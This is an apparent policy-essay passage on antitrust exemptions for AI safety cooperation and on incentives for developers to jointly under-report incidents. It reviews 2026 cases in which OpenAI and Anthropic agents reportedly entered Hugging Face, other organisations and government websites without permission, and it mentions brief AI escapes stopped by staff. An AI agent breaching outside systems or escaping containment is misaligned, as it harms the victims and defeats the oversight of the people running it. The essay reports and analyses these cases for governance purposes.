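*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests several ways to make cooperation legally safer. Congress could extend a law that protects joint research to also cover limits on output that clearly reduce a risk, are temporary, and remain open to review. It could also exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for cybersecurity threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before carrying it out. Congress seems unlikely to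 help soon. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

An exemption that lets developers talk about safety also lets them talk privately about what to report. Suppose safety staff from the four developers meet to compare their ten near-misses. They agree to treat any escape that staff stop within an hour as routine, because counting every brief escape would make the serious ones harder to notice. The argument is reasonable, and some of the people making it may believe it, but the rule also removes seven or eight of the ten events from the record.

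Felstead wants conditions that would stop a safety exemption from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion. The usual conditions, such as forbidding competitors to discuss prices, customers or product plans, would not help much here because the staff in this example discussed none of them. The exemption would not excuse fraud against an insurer or a false report to California, but the staff's definition need not involve either.

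Making the conduct lawful could also remove some of the threats that would otherwise break up such an agreement. A company that confesses to an antitrust crime may escape its penalties, but if the conduct were lawful, there would be no crime to confess. An employee who reported the conversation might also lose the federal protection for people who expose antitrust crimes.

A narrower exemption would let developers exchange the facts of an incident only if they sent the same facts to a regulator at the same time. It would not cover agreements on which incidents to report. The staff in the example could still compare their near-misses and learn from them, and the regulator would receive all ten. America's nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which the regulator receives their institute's reports but the public does not. Developers might write less candid reports for a regulator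 to read, particularly if each report could raise their shared costs. I think that loss of candor is worth accepting, because a principal that never sees the original events cannot judge the definition.

### Who spoke first in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. No rule made either company pay for the other's failures, so these incidents are only limited evidence of how developers would behave under such a rule.

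OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic disclosure in September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

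| Developer | Whose systems the agents entered or probed | Who spoke first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | The victim | Three days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic | Up to about four months after the incidents |
| OpenAI | American government websites | OpenAI | Late September, after incidents over the summer |

No competitor or reporter appears to have disclosed any of these cases before the company did. The delays are hard to interpret because a company may not know what its agents have done. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the large developers, says OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. The delay that matters for concealment starts when a company discovers an incident, and outsiders often cannot tell when that was.

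OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government health website, and in November the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. The same month, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards. Those claims remain unproven. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating how several AI companies disclose and contain such incidents. These complaints and inquiries concern how individual companies behaved.

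No public evidence of joint concealment had appeared by early December, and Anthropic's July disclosure is slight evidence against it. Anthropic could have kept quiet while public attention was on OpenAI, but it revealed its own breaches two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It may have expected questions anyway, or it may have found the breaches only because the attack prompted it to look. In either case, Hugging Face's disclosure may have made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent.

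Developers could most easily hide incidents that have no victim, so the public record contains few of them. Hugging Face had its own reasons to speak, and they did not depend on the liability rule.

Friedman's rule would probably have made little difference in 2026, because OpenAI could presumably have paid on its own for the damage at Hugging Face. Its rivals would have wanted to keep a near-miss at OpenAI quiet only if news of it would have raised their premiums or brought them stricter rules. Insurance limits are small today, so higher premiums would hardly matter, but stricter rules might. Developers who share a regulator already have reason to prefer silence to avoid stricter rules, whether or not they share liability.
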